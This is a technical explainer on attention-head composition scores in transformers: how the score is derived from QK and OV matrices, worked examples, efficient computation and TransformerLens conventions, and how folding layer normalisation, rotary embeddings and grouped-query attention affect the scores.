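# Composition scores for attention heads: what they measure, how they are computed, and where they mislead

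## How one attention head uses the output of another

A composition score estimates, from a transformer's weights alone, how strongly one attention head uses the output of an earlier one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

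*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the composition score as part of an effort to reverse-engineer very small transformers, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. The score's meaning follows mostly from how a head gets its input and where its output goes.

### The residual stream

The vector at each token position is the residual stream. It has d entries and starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Every attention head adds its output to the stream, and so does every MLP, the other main component of a layer, which processes each position separately. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far, so one can work out how much of a later component's input came from a particular earlier one. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication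 channel because it does no processing of its own.

A component reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, and writes to the stream by adding a vector it has multiplied by an output matrix. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that these operations are not opposites. Reading is a projection that takes the dot product of the stream with each row of the input matrix, so everything in the stream contributes unless it is orthogonal to all of those rows. Writing adds a vector that must lie in the span of the output matrix's columns.

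A single head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has d = 768 and a head width of d_head = 64 (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). Each head therefore writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, and each of its reads uses a 64-dimensional subspace and discards the other 704 dimensions. Two heads can share a residual stream and hardly interact if one writes to a subspace that the other does not read.

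Some overlap between the outputs of different heads is unavoidable, whether or not it serves any purpose. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 9,216 output dimensions in total, and these must share the 768 dimensions of the residual stream with the output of the MLPs. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information by reading it and writing its negative.

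The derivations below, like theirs, leave out bias vectors and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read. Most of layer normalisation folds into the neighbouring weights, but one scaling factor remains that varies with the input.

### From four weight matrices to two

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each have d_head rows and d columns, and they turn the stream x_i at position i into a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. The output matrix W_O has d rows and d_head columns and maps vectors of length d_head back to the width of the stream.

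To decide how much position i (the destination) takes from position j (the source), the head computes the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key:

(W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

It divides these attention scores by √d_head. A softmax then turns the scores for position i and everything before it into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. This table of weights is the attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by W_O:

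output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_O can move inside the sum because each A_ij is just a number. The four matrices now appear only in two products, which Elhage and colleagues treat as the real description of the head:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there and how it writes it. (Nanda's glossary writes vectors as rows, so its products appear in the opposite order.) Both matrices are d by d, but each passes through a bottleneck of width d_head, so its rank is at most 64 in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues call running a model with these full matrices "horribly inefficient". They are useful because they describe the head without arbitrary choices. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W_O by W_O R and W_V by R⁻¹ W_V leaves the head's behavior unchanged, so only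 the product W_O W_V has a fixed meaning, not the individual entries of W_O or W_V.

The two matrices have the same shape, but W_QK takes one vector from the destination and one from the source and returns a number, while W_OV takes only the source vector and returns another vector. The destination can therefore affect how much it receives from each source, but not the content, which depends on the source alone.

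### Q-, K- and V-composition

Now take a writing head in one layer and a reading head in a later one, with a prime marking everything that belongs to the reading head. The writing head adds o_i = Σ_m A_im W_OV x_m to the stream at position i. If nothing else has changed the stream in between, the reading head's input is x_i + o_i, and its attention score for the pair i, j, before the division by √d_head, splits into four terms:

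(x_i + o_i)ᵀ W_QK′ (x_j + o_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK′ x_j + o_iᵀ W_QK′ x_j + x_iᵀ W_QK′ o_j + o_iᵀ W_QK′ o_j

The first term does not depend on the writing head. In the second, the writing head's output at the destination enters the reading head's query, which is Q-composition. In the third, its output at the source enters the key, which is K-composition. The last term has output from earlier heads in both the query and the key. Elhage and colleagues think some two-layer models use a term of this kind, with two different earlier heads, to match more than one token of context. A score for a single writing head and a single kind of input does not capture it.

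V-composition happens in the other half of the computation. The reading head moves o_j along with everything else at the source, so its output at i includes

Σ_j Σ_m A_ij′ A_jm W_OV′ W_OV x_m

Nanda illustrates all three with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". At "in", an earlier component may have computed that a place name should come next, and a later head can use this in its query (Q). At "Tower", an earlier component may have marked the end of a proper noun, and the later head can use this in its key (K). The stream at "Tower" may also hold the tower's location, Paris, which the later head can carry over to "in" through its value (V). These examples are made up, and a real head can easily combine more than one of the three types.

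Q- and K-composition change where the reading head attends. The writing head's output contributes to the attention scores, which the softmax normalizes together for each destination, so the result cannot be rewritten as one more head that moves information from m to i.

In V-composition, if both attention patterns are held fixed, no non-linear step remains between the two heads, and the double sum above has exactly the form of a single head's output. Its attention pattern is the matrix product A′A and its OV matrix is W_OV′ W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but no single heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do whatever would be useful there. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but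 Yamagiwa and colleagues count 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer head with a later-layer one, each a candidate virtual head.

### Virtual weights

The products that came out of this are W_QK′ᵀ W_OV for Q-composition (up to a transpose), W_QK′ W_OV for K-composition and W_OV′ W_OV for V-composition. Writing the second one out in full shows where the two heads meet:

W_QK′ W_OV = W_Q′ᵀ (W_K′ W_O) W_V

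The factor in brackets is the reading head's key weights times the writing head's output weights, a 64 by 64 matrix in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for any matrix formed by multiplying one component's input weights by an earlier component's output weights. The model never stores these matrices, but they exist implicitly for every pair of components, even those many layers apart, because the components in between only add to the stream.

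If every row of W_K′ is orthogonal to every column of W_O, the bracket is zero. The first head's output then cannot enter the second head's keys directly on any text, though it could still reach them through a third component. A large bracket means that the output can enter the keys directly, but whether it does depends on the text.

### The induction circuit

The standard example of composition is a two-head circuit that continues repeated text. Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the first head as a previous-token head, which copies information from each token into the position after it, and the second as the induction head.

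Take the sequence A B C A, where the model has to predict what follows the last A. The previous-token head runs at every position:

| Position | Token | Previous-token head attends to | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing earlier | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | position 1 | "the token before this was A" |
| 3 | C | position 2 | "the token before this was B" |
| 4 | A | position 3 | "the token before this was C" |

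In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 builds its query from the token there, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 2, and the head attends there. Its value weights read the embedding of the token at position 2, which is B. The OV matrix copies B to position 4 in a form that makes the model more likely to output B.

This is K-composition because the previous-token head's output is at the source position and is read through W_K′. If the previous-token head at position 2 attends only to position 1, the K-term for destination 4 and source 2 is x_4ᵀ W_QK′ W_OV x_1. The tokens at positions 4 and 1 are both A. For the circuit to work on any A, the product W_QK′ W_OV must give a large number when the tokens on both sides are the same and smaller numbers when they differ. This minimal version doesn't use Q-composition or V-composition.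 Matching A doesn't require the query at position 4 to include "the token before this was C", and if the value at position 2 included "the token before this was A", the head would tend to copy A instead of B.

A one-layer model cannot implement this. Its key at position 2 can depend only on the token B and the position, so a head that matches A with A attends to the earlier A at position 1, one place before the answer.

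Some induction heads may not rely on composition with a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available to models such as GPT-2 that keep position embeddings in the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues avoid the issue by defining induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help, the head must attend back to the right token and raise that token's probability. They chose this definition because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs.

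### Measuring a matrix without any text

Despite that difficulty, working from the weights avoids some limits of the usual alternative, which is to run the model on chosen sentences and intervene on its heads. Intervention can show in detail what the heads do on those sentences, but, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, the findings depend on the inputs. The weights are the same for every input, and researchers can use them to examine all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small with some matrix multiplication, without first guessing which behaviour to test.

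A description that holds for all texts includes connections that no real text uses. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The largest virtual weight leading directly from the token "IN" to the model's predictions favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set.

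Working from the weights also requires a way to measure the size of a matrix product. The Frobenius norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has squared entries 9, 0, 16 and 25, which add up to 50, so its norm is √50, or about 7.07.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what this number is made of. It splits a matrix into independent channels, each with an input direction, an output direction at right angles to those of the other channels, and a gain, the singular value. For the example:

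- The input direction (1, 1)/√2 comes out along (1, 3)/√10, stretched by √45, about 6.71.
- The input direction (1, −1)/√2 comes out along (3, −1)/√10, stretched by √5, about 2.24.

The squared gains, 45 and 5, again add up to 50, because the squared Frobenius norm of any matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. A head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 channels with nonzero gain. The head reads along their input directions and writes along their output directions.

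The norm depends only on the gains, so rotating the space leaves it unchanged. This suits the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. If we rotated the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues also interpret the norm as a typical output length. If the entries of the input x are uncorrelated and have mean square one, the average of ‖Mx‖² is ‖M‖_F². This interpretation assumes that the inputs favour no direction, which is generally not true of the vectors in a real model's stream.

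Suppose the example matrix belongs to a reading head, and an earlier head writes only along (1, 1)/√2. The matrix applies a gain of 6.71 to that output. If the earlier head wrote along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the gain would be a third as large. The Frobenius norm of the product of the two heads' matrices combines these gains over every direction in which the earlier head writes. The composition score divides that norm by the norm of each head's matrix, so large weights alone do not produce a high score.

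## The formula and the weights that go into it

Elhage and colleagues use one formula for all three kinds of composition:

score = ‖M W_OV‖_F / (‖M‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)

W_OV is the OV matrix of the writing head. M comes from the reading head and depends on the kind of composition:

| Composition | M | Factor where the two heads meet |
|---|---|---|
| Q | W_QK′ᵀ = W_K′ᵀ W_Q′ | W_Q′ W_O |
| K | W_QK′ = W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ | W_K′ W_O |
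| V | W_OV′ = W_O′ W_V′ | W_V′ W_O |

The first row has a transpose because the QK matrix takes the query's input on its left and the key's input on its right. Without the transpose, the first row would give the K-composition score. In the query-side term o_iᵀ W_QK′ x_j, the writing head's output is on the left. Substituting o_i = Σ_m A_im W_OV x_m leaves the matrix W_OVᵀ W_QK′ between x_m and x_j. Transposing this product gives W_QK′ᵀ W_OV, which has the same Frobenius norm and puts the reading head first, as in the other two rows.

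The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when M zeroes out everything the writing head can write. It can't exceed 1 because M stretches no vector by more than its largest gain, so ‖M W_OV‖_F is at most that gain times ‖W_OV‖_F, and the largest gain is at most ‖M‖_F, which combines all the gains. The score is exactly 1 only if M has a single channel with nonzero gain and the writing head writes only along that channel's input direction, so a head with 64 working channels can't reach it.

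By default, Elhage and colleagues then compute the same ratio for random matrices of the same shapes and subtract the average from every score. The heads of a model normally all have the same shape, so this baseline is constant and doesn't change the ranking of the pairs. After the subtraction, a pair that scores zero composes about as much as random matrices do, and a pair with a negative score composes less. Yamagiwa and colleagues define the score without this step, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

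### A small case by hand

Take a residual stream with three dimensions and two heads of width 2.

The writing head's W_V has the rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and its W_O has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). So the head copies axis 2 of the source to axis 1 of the destination, and axis 3 to axis 3 multiplied by three.

The reading head's W_Q′ has rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so its queries depend on axes 1 and 3 of the stream. Its W_K′ has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so its keys depend on axes 1 and 2.

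Multiplying out gives the two full matrices:

- W_OV has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Its squared entries add up to 10.
- W_QK′ has the rows (2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its squared entries add up to 5.

The denominator is √10 × √5 = √50, or about 7.07.

For K-composition, the product W_QK′ W_OV has one nonzero entry, 2, so the score is 2/7.07 = 0.283. The writing head writes on axes 1 and 3, but the keys use only axis 1.

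For Q-composition, the product W_QK′ᵀ W_OV has two nonzero entries, 2 and 3. Its norm is √13, about 3.61, and the score is 0.510. The queries use both axes that the writing head writes to. The same pair of heads therefore has quite different scores for Q- and K-composition, and omitting the transpose would have given 0.283 for both.

### Computing the score from small matrices

A computer can get the score without the d by d matrices. With B = W_K′ W_O for the factor where the heads meet, the K-composition product is W_Q′ᵀ B W_V. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix X equals the trace of X Xᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries), so

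‖W_QK′ W_OV‖_F² = tr(W_Q′ᵀ B W_V W_Vᵀ Bᵀ W_Q′)

Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged. With W_Q′ moved, this becomes

‖W_QK′ W_OV‖_F² = tr[(W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ) B (W_V W_Vᵀ) Bᵀ]

Every factor is now d_head by d_head. The same step works for the denominator:

‖W_QK′‖_F² = tr[(W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ)(W_K′ W_K′ᵀ)]

‖W_OV‖_F² = tr[(W_Oᵀ W_O)(W_V W_Vᵀ)]

In the small case, W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, W_V W_Vᵀ has 1 and 9, and B has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The trace is 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4, and its square root is 2, the same value found above.

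For Q-composition, B becomes W_Q′ W_O and the first factor becomes W_K′ W_K′ᵀ. For V-composition they become W_V′ W_O and W_O′ᵀ W_O′.

For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, multiplying the two 768 by 768 matrices takes about 453 million multiplications. Computing B takes about 3.1 million, and the rest of the trace about half a million, if the products that involve only one head are already available. A script can compute those products once per head and reuse them for every pair. Elhage and colleagues generally advise keeping such matrices in factored form and splitting a long product at its narrowest point.

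The reordering is valid inside the trace but not inside the norm, because ‖XY‖_F and ‖YX‖_F generally differ. (The software behind the first published figure of composition scores confused the two.)

### Weights that only one head uses

Only B combines weights from both heads, but the trace also contains W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ and W_V W_Vᵀ. These change the score a good deal even when B stays fixed.

If the writing head's two value gains in the small case are exchanged, so that W_V has the rows (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), B and the denominator stay the same. The K-composition score nevertheless rises from 0.283 to 0.849, because the head now puts most of its output on the axis that the keys use. If instead the second row of W_Q′ is changed from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 5), B again stays the same, but the score falls to 0.117. This is because the reading head's attention now depends mostly on the second key dimension,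 to which the writing head contributes nothing.

It makes sense for K-composition to include the query weights, because a key affects attention only through its dot product with a query. A change to a key dimension that the queries hardly use makes little difference to attention. The composition score is about the effect on the attention score, not just how much enters the key vector.

The outer factors also keep the score from depending on an arbitrary choice of query and key weights. As with W_O and W_V, only the product of these weights has a fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W_K′ by R W_K′ and W_Q′ by (R⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q′ can change B and its norm, but it leaves W_QK′ and the full composition score unchanged. A simplified score that uses only W_K′ and W_O, which Yamagiwa and colleagues include as a baseline, can change under the same replacement.

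One drawback is that the query weights count at full size in every direction, even directions in which no actual destination vector has a large component.

### The calculation in TransformerLens

Researchers often compute these scores with TransformerLens, a Python library for loading pretrained language models and examining their weights and activations. The `all_composition_scores` method of its `HookedTransformer` class takes the kind of composition and returns an array with four indices, which give the first head's layer and number and the second head's layer and number. For GPT-2 small, this array has 20,736 entries, fewer than half of them for pairs whose first head is in an earlier layer than the second.

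TransformerLens also has a class for matrices of the form used here, *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, which represents a matrix as a product of two smaller ones and calculates the norm, eigenvalues and SVD efficiently. It can compute the full product too, but according to the documentation this takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of GPU memory.

The order of the factors can cause mistakes when translating the formulas into code. TransformerLens, like Nanda's glossary, treats vectors as rows, so its OV matrix is W_V W_O. Its *transformer_lens.components* module notes this difference from Elhage and colleagues' paper. In this convention, the OV matrix is the transpose of the one above, the QK matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, is the same, and the writing head's matrix goes first. Q-composition then uses the reading head's QK matrix as it stands, and K-composition uses its transpose. Combining the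 library's order with the paper's placement of the transposes would swap the Q and K scores.

### The coordinates of the residual stream

The score does not depend on the coordinates inside a head. It does depend on the coordinates of the residual stream.

Rotations are harmless, since they leave Frobenius norms unchanged. But a transformer without normalisation layers behaves the same under a much larger set of changes. Take any invertible d by d matrix A. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by A on the left, including the embeddings, and everything that reads from it by A⁻¹ on the right. The stream now holds Ax wherever it held x, and every read undoes the change:

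(W_K′ A⁻¹)(A x) = W_K′ x

All queries, keys, values and predictions are unchanged. The product W_K′ W_O, where the two heads meet, is also unchanged, because W_K′ A⁻¹ A W_O = W_K′ W_O. But W_OV becomes A W_OV A⁻¹ and W_QK′ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_QK′ A⁻¹, so their product becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_QK′ W_OV A⁻¹. The norms of both matrices and of their product therefore change.

In the small case, if A stretches axis 2 by a factor of 3, the row (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1/3, 0) in both W_K′ and W_V, and nothing else changes. The squared numerator becomes 4/9 and the squared norms in the denominator become 4 + 1/9 and 9 + 1/9, so the K-composition score falls from 0.283 to 0.109. If A shrinks axis 2 by a factor of 3 instead, the score is 0.392. A model with these two heads would make the same predictions in all three versions.

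Yamagiwa and colleagues make the same point with a slightly different calculation. They insert A A⁻¹ between the two heads' matrices, which leaves the product unchanged but changes the norms in the denominator. They list this as one of the score's limitations.

A is not random in a trained model. The initial weights have a similar scale in all directions, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, penalizes some choices of A less than others. This probably keeps trained models away from extreme cases, but it does not make the resulting basis the right one for measuring composition.

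The objection is also much weaker for models that normalise the stream. Almost all language models do, including the small ones that Elhage and colleagues analysed. But for these models, we have to choose which version of the weights to use.

### What layer normalisation does

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm) to a copy of the stream vector before each attention layer and each MLP. The operation has four steps:

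1. It subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries from each entry.
2. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the entries.
3. It multiplies each entry by its own learned gain, γ.
4. It adds a learned bias, β.

The head applies its query, key and value weights to the output of step 4. In a model like GPT-2, the stored W_K′ therefore acts on a vector in which some residual stream dimensions may have become several times larger relative to others, not on the residual stream itself.

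Steps 1 and 3 are fixed linear maps. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by the centring matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of all ones. It removes one direction of the stream and leaves the other d − 1 alone. The gain is a diagonal matrix D with the entries of γ. Both can move into the weights that follow:

W_K′ → W_K′ D C

and likewise for W_Q′ and W_V′. Interpretability researchers call this folding. The bias β turns into a constant added to each query, key and value, which the composition score ignores along with all other biases.

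Centring the writing weights, which means replacing W_O with C W_O, is a separate change. It doesn't affect the model's predictions, because every read begins by removing the all-ones direction, so nothing a head writes along that direction has any effect. Once folding has put C into the reading weights, centring W_O doesn't change the numerator of the score either, since applying C twice is the same as applying it once. It can reduce ‖W_OV‖_F in the denominator but can't increase it, so the score of a writing head rises or stays the same.

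The second step, dividing by the standard deviation, can't be folded into the weights because the standard deviation depends on the text and the position. But it scales the whole vector by one number, so it doesn't change the proportions in which different heads' outputs enter a given read. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weight on every path through that normalisation, and they warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. They suggest training models with batch normalisation instead, because it uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance after training and so could be folded in completely.

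The composition score omits this scale. When the stream at some position has a very large norm because many components have written to it, a given head's output makes up a smaller part of what later heads read there, but its composition scores with those heads don't change.

The normalisation also solves most of the problem with A. Stretching the stream along one axis changes its standard deviation by an amount that depends on the input, so the reading weights can no longer undo the change exactly. After folding and centring, the changes of basis that preserve the model's behaviour are essentially rotations and a uniform rescaling of the stream, and neither affects the score. The stored weights remain ambiguous, because doubling one entry of γ and halving the matching column of W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head of that layer changes the scores without changing the model's behaviour.

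A good reason to use the folded and centred weights is that they describe what a head reads from the stream, whereas the stored weights describe what it reads from the vector after the gain is applied. This doesn't show, however, that distances in the stream's own coordinates reflect how much each direction matters to the model.

### How far the scores move in GPT-2 small

The choice makes a large difference in practice. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the scores for GPT-2 small from the stored weights and again from the folded and centred ones. For each kind of composition they took the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads. Of these 60 pairs, only 16 appear in both versions:

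| Composition | Pairs in both top-20 lists |
|---|---|
| Q | 1 |
| K | 4 |
| V | 11 |

One loading option leaves GPT-2 small's output identical but changes almost the entire list of head pairs with the strongest Q-composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a different measure, the Projection Kernel. It describes the subspace that each head uses by perpendicular directions of length one, then adds up the squared cosines between one head's directions and the other's. The result depends only on how far the subspaces overlap, not on the singular values. By this measure, 57 of the 60 pairs stay the same.

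They also compared the whole set of scores, not only the top of the ranking, and extended the formula to all 16 combinations of query, key, value and output weights, such as one head's queries with another head's keys. The correlation between the two versions is lower where query or key weights are involved, dropping to 0.546 for one combination with key weights. Scores for combinations of only value and output weights change much less.

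After preprocessing, many of the same pairs of heads rank near the top for both Q- and K-composition, so the two scores distinguish less between a head's queries and its keys. High scores between distant layers also appear for Q and K, whereas the stored weights produce them only for V-composition. The shared gain may account for some of the similarity, since it enlarges the same stream dimensions in a layer's queries and keys, but it can't be the full explanation. The same gain also scales the value weights, and their scores change far less. Yamagiwa and colleagues do not explain that difference.

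They treat the instability as a weakness of the composition score, which is fair when comparing published numbers. But the stored weights leave out a step of the computation, and a measure of how strongly one head reads another should change when folding restores that step. The Projection Kernel stays nearly constant because the subspaces that the heads read and write are almost the same before and after folding. Folding must therefore mainly change how strongly the heads use the directions within those subspaces. The composition score, unlike the Projection Kernel, takes those strengths into account.

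In the stored weights of GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrices is large in the first layer and decreases with depth, while the norm of the OV matrices gradually increases. Dividing by the norms should make the score independent of these differences in scale. But for V-composition, Yamagiwa and colleagues find that pairs with a larger denominator tend to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.386 over the 9,504 pairs. They suggest that large norms can keep a score low.

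Matrix size itself can't explain the correlation between norm and score, because multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves the score unchanged. Something else must vary with the norm, perhaps how a head's gain is distributed over its channels, or how much heads in different layers actually compose. Either way, a head's layer helps predict its score, and comparisons across layers need to allow for this.

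Many researchers use whichever version of the weights their software loads by default. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 2.16.1 of TransformerLens, from June 2025, folds and centres the weights by default when it loads a model into its `HookedTransformer` class. Version 3.0.0, from April 2026, introduced a replacement class that keeps the original weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. Version 4.0.0, from September 2026, removed the older class. Rerunning an analysis of GPT-2 small after an upgrade can change the list of top pairs even when the formula stays the same, so a published score needs the preprocessing stated next to it.

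### Rotary position embeddings

The formulas for Q- and K-composition assume that a head has one fixed QK matrix. This holds for GPT-2, which adds a learned position vector to the residual stream at the start, and for Elhage and colleagues' small models, which add position vectors just before the query and key weights, outside the stream. In both cases the position vectors are additional inputs to the same matrix.

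Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. A head with RoPE divides its query and key dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the attention score before scaling is

(R_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K x_j

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. For weight-based analysis, this means that the linear transformation changes with position and that attention scores depend on positional information the residual stream does not contain, according to a footnote in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

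A head with RoPE therefore has a separate QK matrix, W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K, for each distance between query and key, and so has separate Q- and K-composition scores for each distance. In the efficient formula for K-composition, W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ becomes Rᵀ W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ R, and the norm of the QK matrix also depends on R.

In the small case, rotation can halve the K-composition score. If the two query and key dimensions form one rotating pair, then at a distance where the rotation angle is φ, the squared numerator is 4 cos²φ + sin²φ, and the denominator happens to stay the same. The score is 0.283 when φ is zero and 0.141 when φ is a right angle. It changes because the writing head's output falls on a single key dimension, and the rotation determines whether that dimension is paired with the strong query weight or the weak one.

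Applying the original formula to a model with RoPE sets the rotation R to the identity, which gives the score for a token attending to itself. This score is of little interest for a head that mostly attends to earlier tokens. One could compute the score at the distances where a head usually attends, or average the squared norms over a range of distances, but both options require choosing distances, which the original definition didn't. V-composition is unaffected because RoPE doesn't rotate the values. The norm of W_K′ W_O on its own is also unaffected, since multiplying by a rotation on the left doesn't change it.

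### Heads that share keys and values

The definition also assumes that every head has its own four weight matrices. Under grouped-query attention (GQA), which many newer models use to speed up inference, several query heads share one set of key and value weights. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, one of two additional models that Yamagiwa and colleagues study, has 14 query heads per layer but only two key and value heads, so seven query heads share each W_K and W_V.

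Yamagiwa and colleagues copy the shared key and value weights to every query head that uses them, then compute the scores as usual. The formula still works because the resulting QK and OV matrices describe the heads correctly, but the scores within a group are no longer independent evidence. When seven heads with the same W_K′ read from one earlier head, the factor W_K′ W_O is identical for all seven, so their K-composition scores differ only because of their query weights. For V-composition, the shared factor is W_V′ W_O and the differences come from the output weights W_O′. Seven high scores in one group may therefore reflect a single match between the earlier head and the shared weights.

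A measure that uses only the two matrices that connect the heads can't distinguish between heads in the same group. The Projection Kernel therefore produces many tied values in Qwen2, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave the model out of part of their analysis. They expect similar difficulties with multi-query attention, where all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, and with multi-head latent attention, where the heads compute their keys and values from one compressed vector.

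Qwen2 also replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean. The gain still folds into the reading weights. However, centring the writing weights would now change the model's predictions, because it removes the all-ones direction from W_O, and with RMSNorm the heads read that direction like any other.

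## What a high or low value means

Composition scores range from 0 to 1, but what counts as a high score depends on the pair of heads. In GPT-2 small, a score of 0.1 would be close to the highest that some pairs' weights allow. For other pairs it would be unremarkable, because random weights of the same kind would reach 0.1 in about fifty of the model's 9,504 pairs. The difference comes from how each head distributes its gain over its 64 channels, which the SVD describes precisely.

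### A weighted average of squared cosines

Let channel i of the reading head's matrix M have input direction a_i, output direction p_i and gain α_i. Let channel j of the writing head's OV matrix have input direction q_j, output direction b_j and gain β_j. The two matrices are then sums over their channels:

M = Σ_i α_i p_i a_iᵀ

W_OV = Σ_j β_j b_j q_jᵀ

In their product, every output direction of the writing head meets every input direction of the reading head:

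M W_OV = Σ_i Σ_j α_i β_j (a_iᵀ b_j) p_i q_jᵀ

All these directions have length one, so a_iᵀ b_j is the cosine of the angle θ_ij between a_i and b_j. The p_i are at right angles to each other, and so are the q_j. The squared norm of the product is therefore just the sum of the squared coefficients:

‖M W_OV‖_F² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i² β_j² cos² θ_ij

Dividing by the squared norms of the two matrices, Σ_i α_i² and Σ_j β_j², turns the squared gains into shares. With r_i for channel i's share of the reading head's total squared gain, and w_j for channel j's share of the writing head's,

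score² = Σ_i Σ_j r_i w_j cos² θ_ij

The products r_i w_j add up to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines, and strong channels dominate it. A channel with three times the gain of another has nine times the share. If this holds in both heads, the squared cosine between the two strong directions gets 81 times the weight of the squared cosine between the two weak ones.

The score does not depend on the output directions p_i or the input directions q_j. For K-composition, these are the directions on the query side and the directions that the writing head reads at its own source. The induction circuit requires the product to match a token with an earlier copy of itself, which depends on how the p_i line up with the q_j. Two products can therefore have the same score even though only one of them does this. Squaring also removes the sign, so replacing W_OV with −W_OV would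 make the induction head avoid the matching position without changing its K-composition score.

The average is easiest to interpret when one head has a single channel. If the writing head writes only along b, the squared score is ‖M b‖² / ‖M‖_F², the fraction of the reading head's squared gain that lies along b. If the reading head reads only along a, the squared score is the fraction of the writing head's squared gain that goes to a. In both cases the score also depends on the other head's remaining channels. For example, a reading head with 64 equal channels, one of them exactly along b, reads everything the writing head writes, but only 1/64 of its squared gain lies along b, so the squared score is 1/64 and the score is 0.125.

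The averaging also means that the score can be 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions align. A score of 1 requires every pair of directions with nonzero weight to have a squared cosine of 1, and no direction can align with two others that are perpendicular to each other.

### Strong directions and shared dimensions

A high score doesn't require a large shared subspace. Suppose a writing head has gain 3 along e1 and gain 1 along e2, where e1, e2 and e3 are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The squared gains are 9 and 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Compare two possible reading heads:

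- Reader A has gain 3 on e1 and gain 1 on e3. Only e1 overlaps with the writing head, so the squared score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the score is 0.90.
- Reader B has gain 1 on e1 and gain 3 on e2. Both directions overlap, so the squared score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the score is 0.42.

Reader A loses everything on e2 and still scores more than twice as high as reader B, which loses nothing. Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the score because, as here, the alignment of a few dominant directions can outweigh the overlap of the subspaces as a whole. Their Projection Kernel does not use the gains and would rank reader B first.

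The weighting makes the score a poor guide to how many dimensions two heads share. As an estimate of how much signal gets through, the score ranks the two readers correctly, provided that the inputs to the writing head favour no direction. Suppose instead that the source vectors typically have a component five times as large along the weak channel's input as along the strong channel's. The head then writes 5 units along e2 for every 3 along e1. Its shares are 9/34 and 25/34 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and the same calculation gives 0.49 for reader A and 0.83 for reader B.

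### The chance level

If training never adapted two heads to each other, their directions might be unrelated. We can find the score this would produce by fixing an input direction a and choosing a unit vector b at random in the same d-dimensional space. The squared components of b along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and they have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. If a is one of the axes, the average squared cosine between a and b is 1/d.

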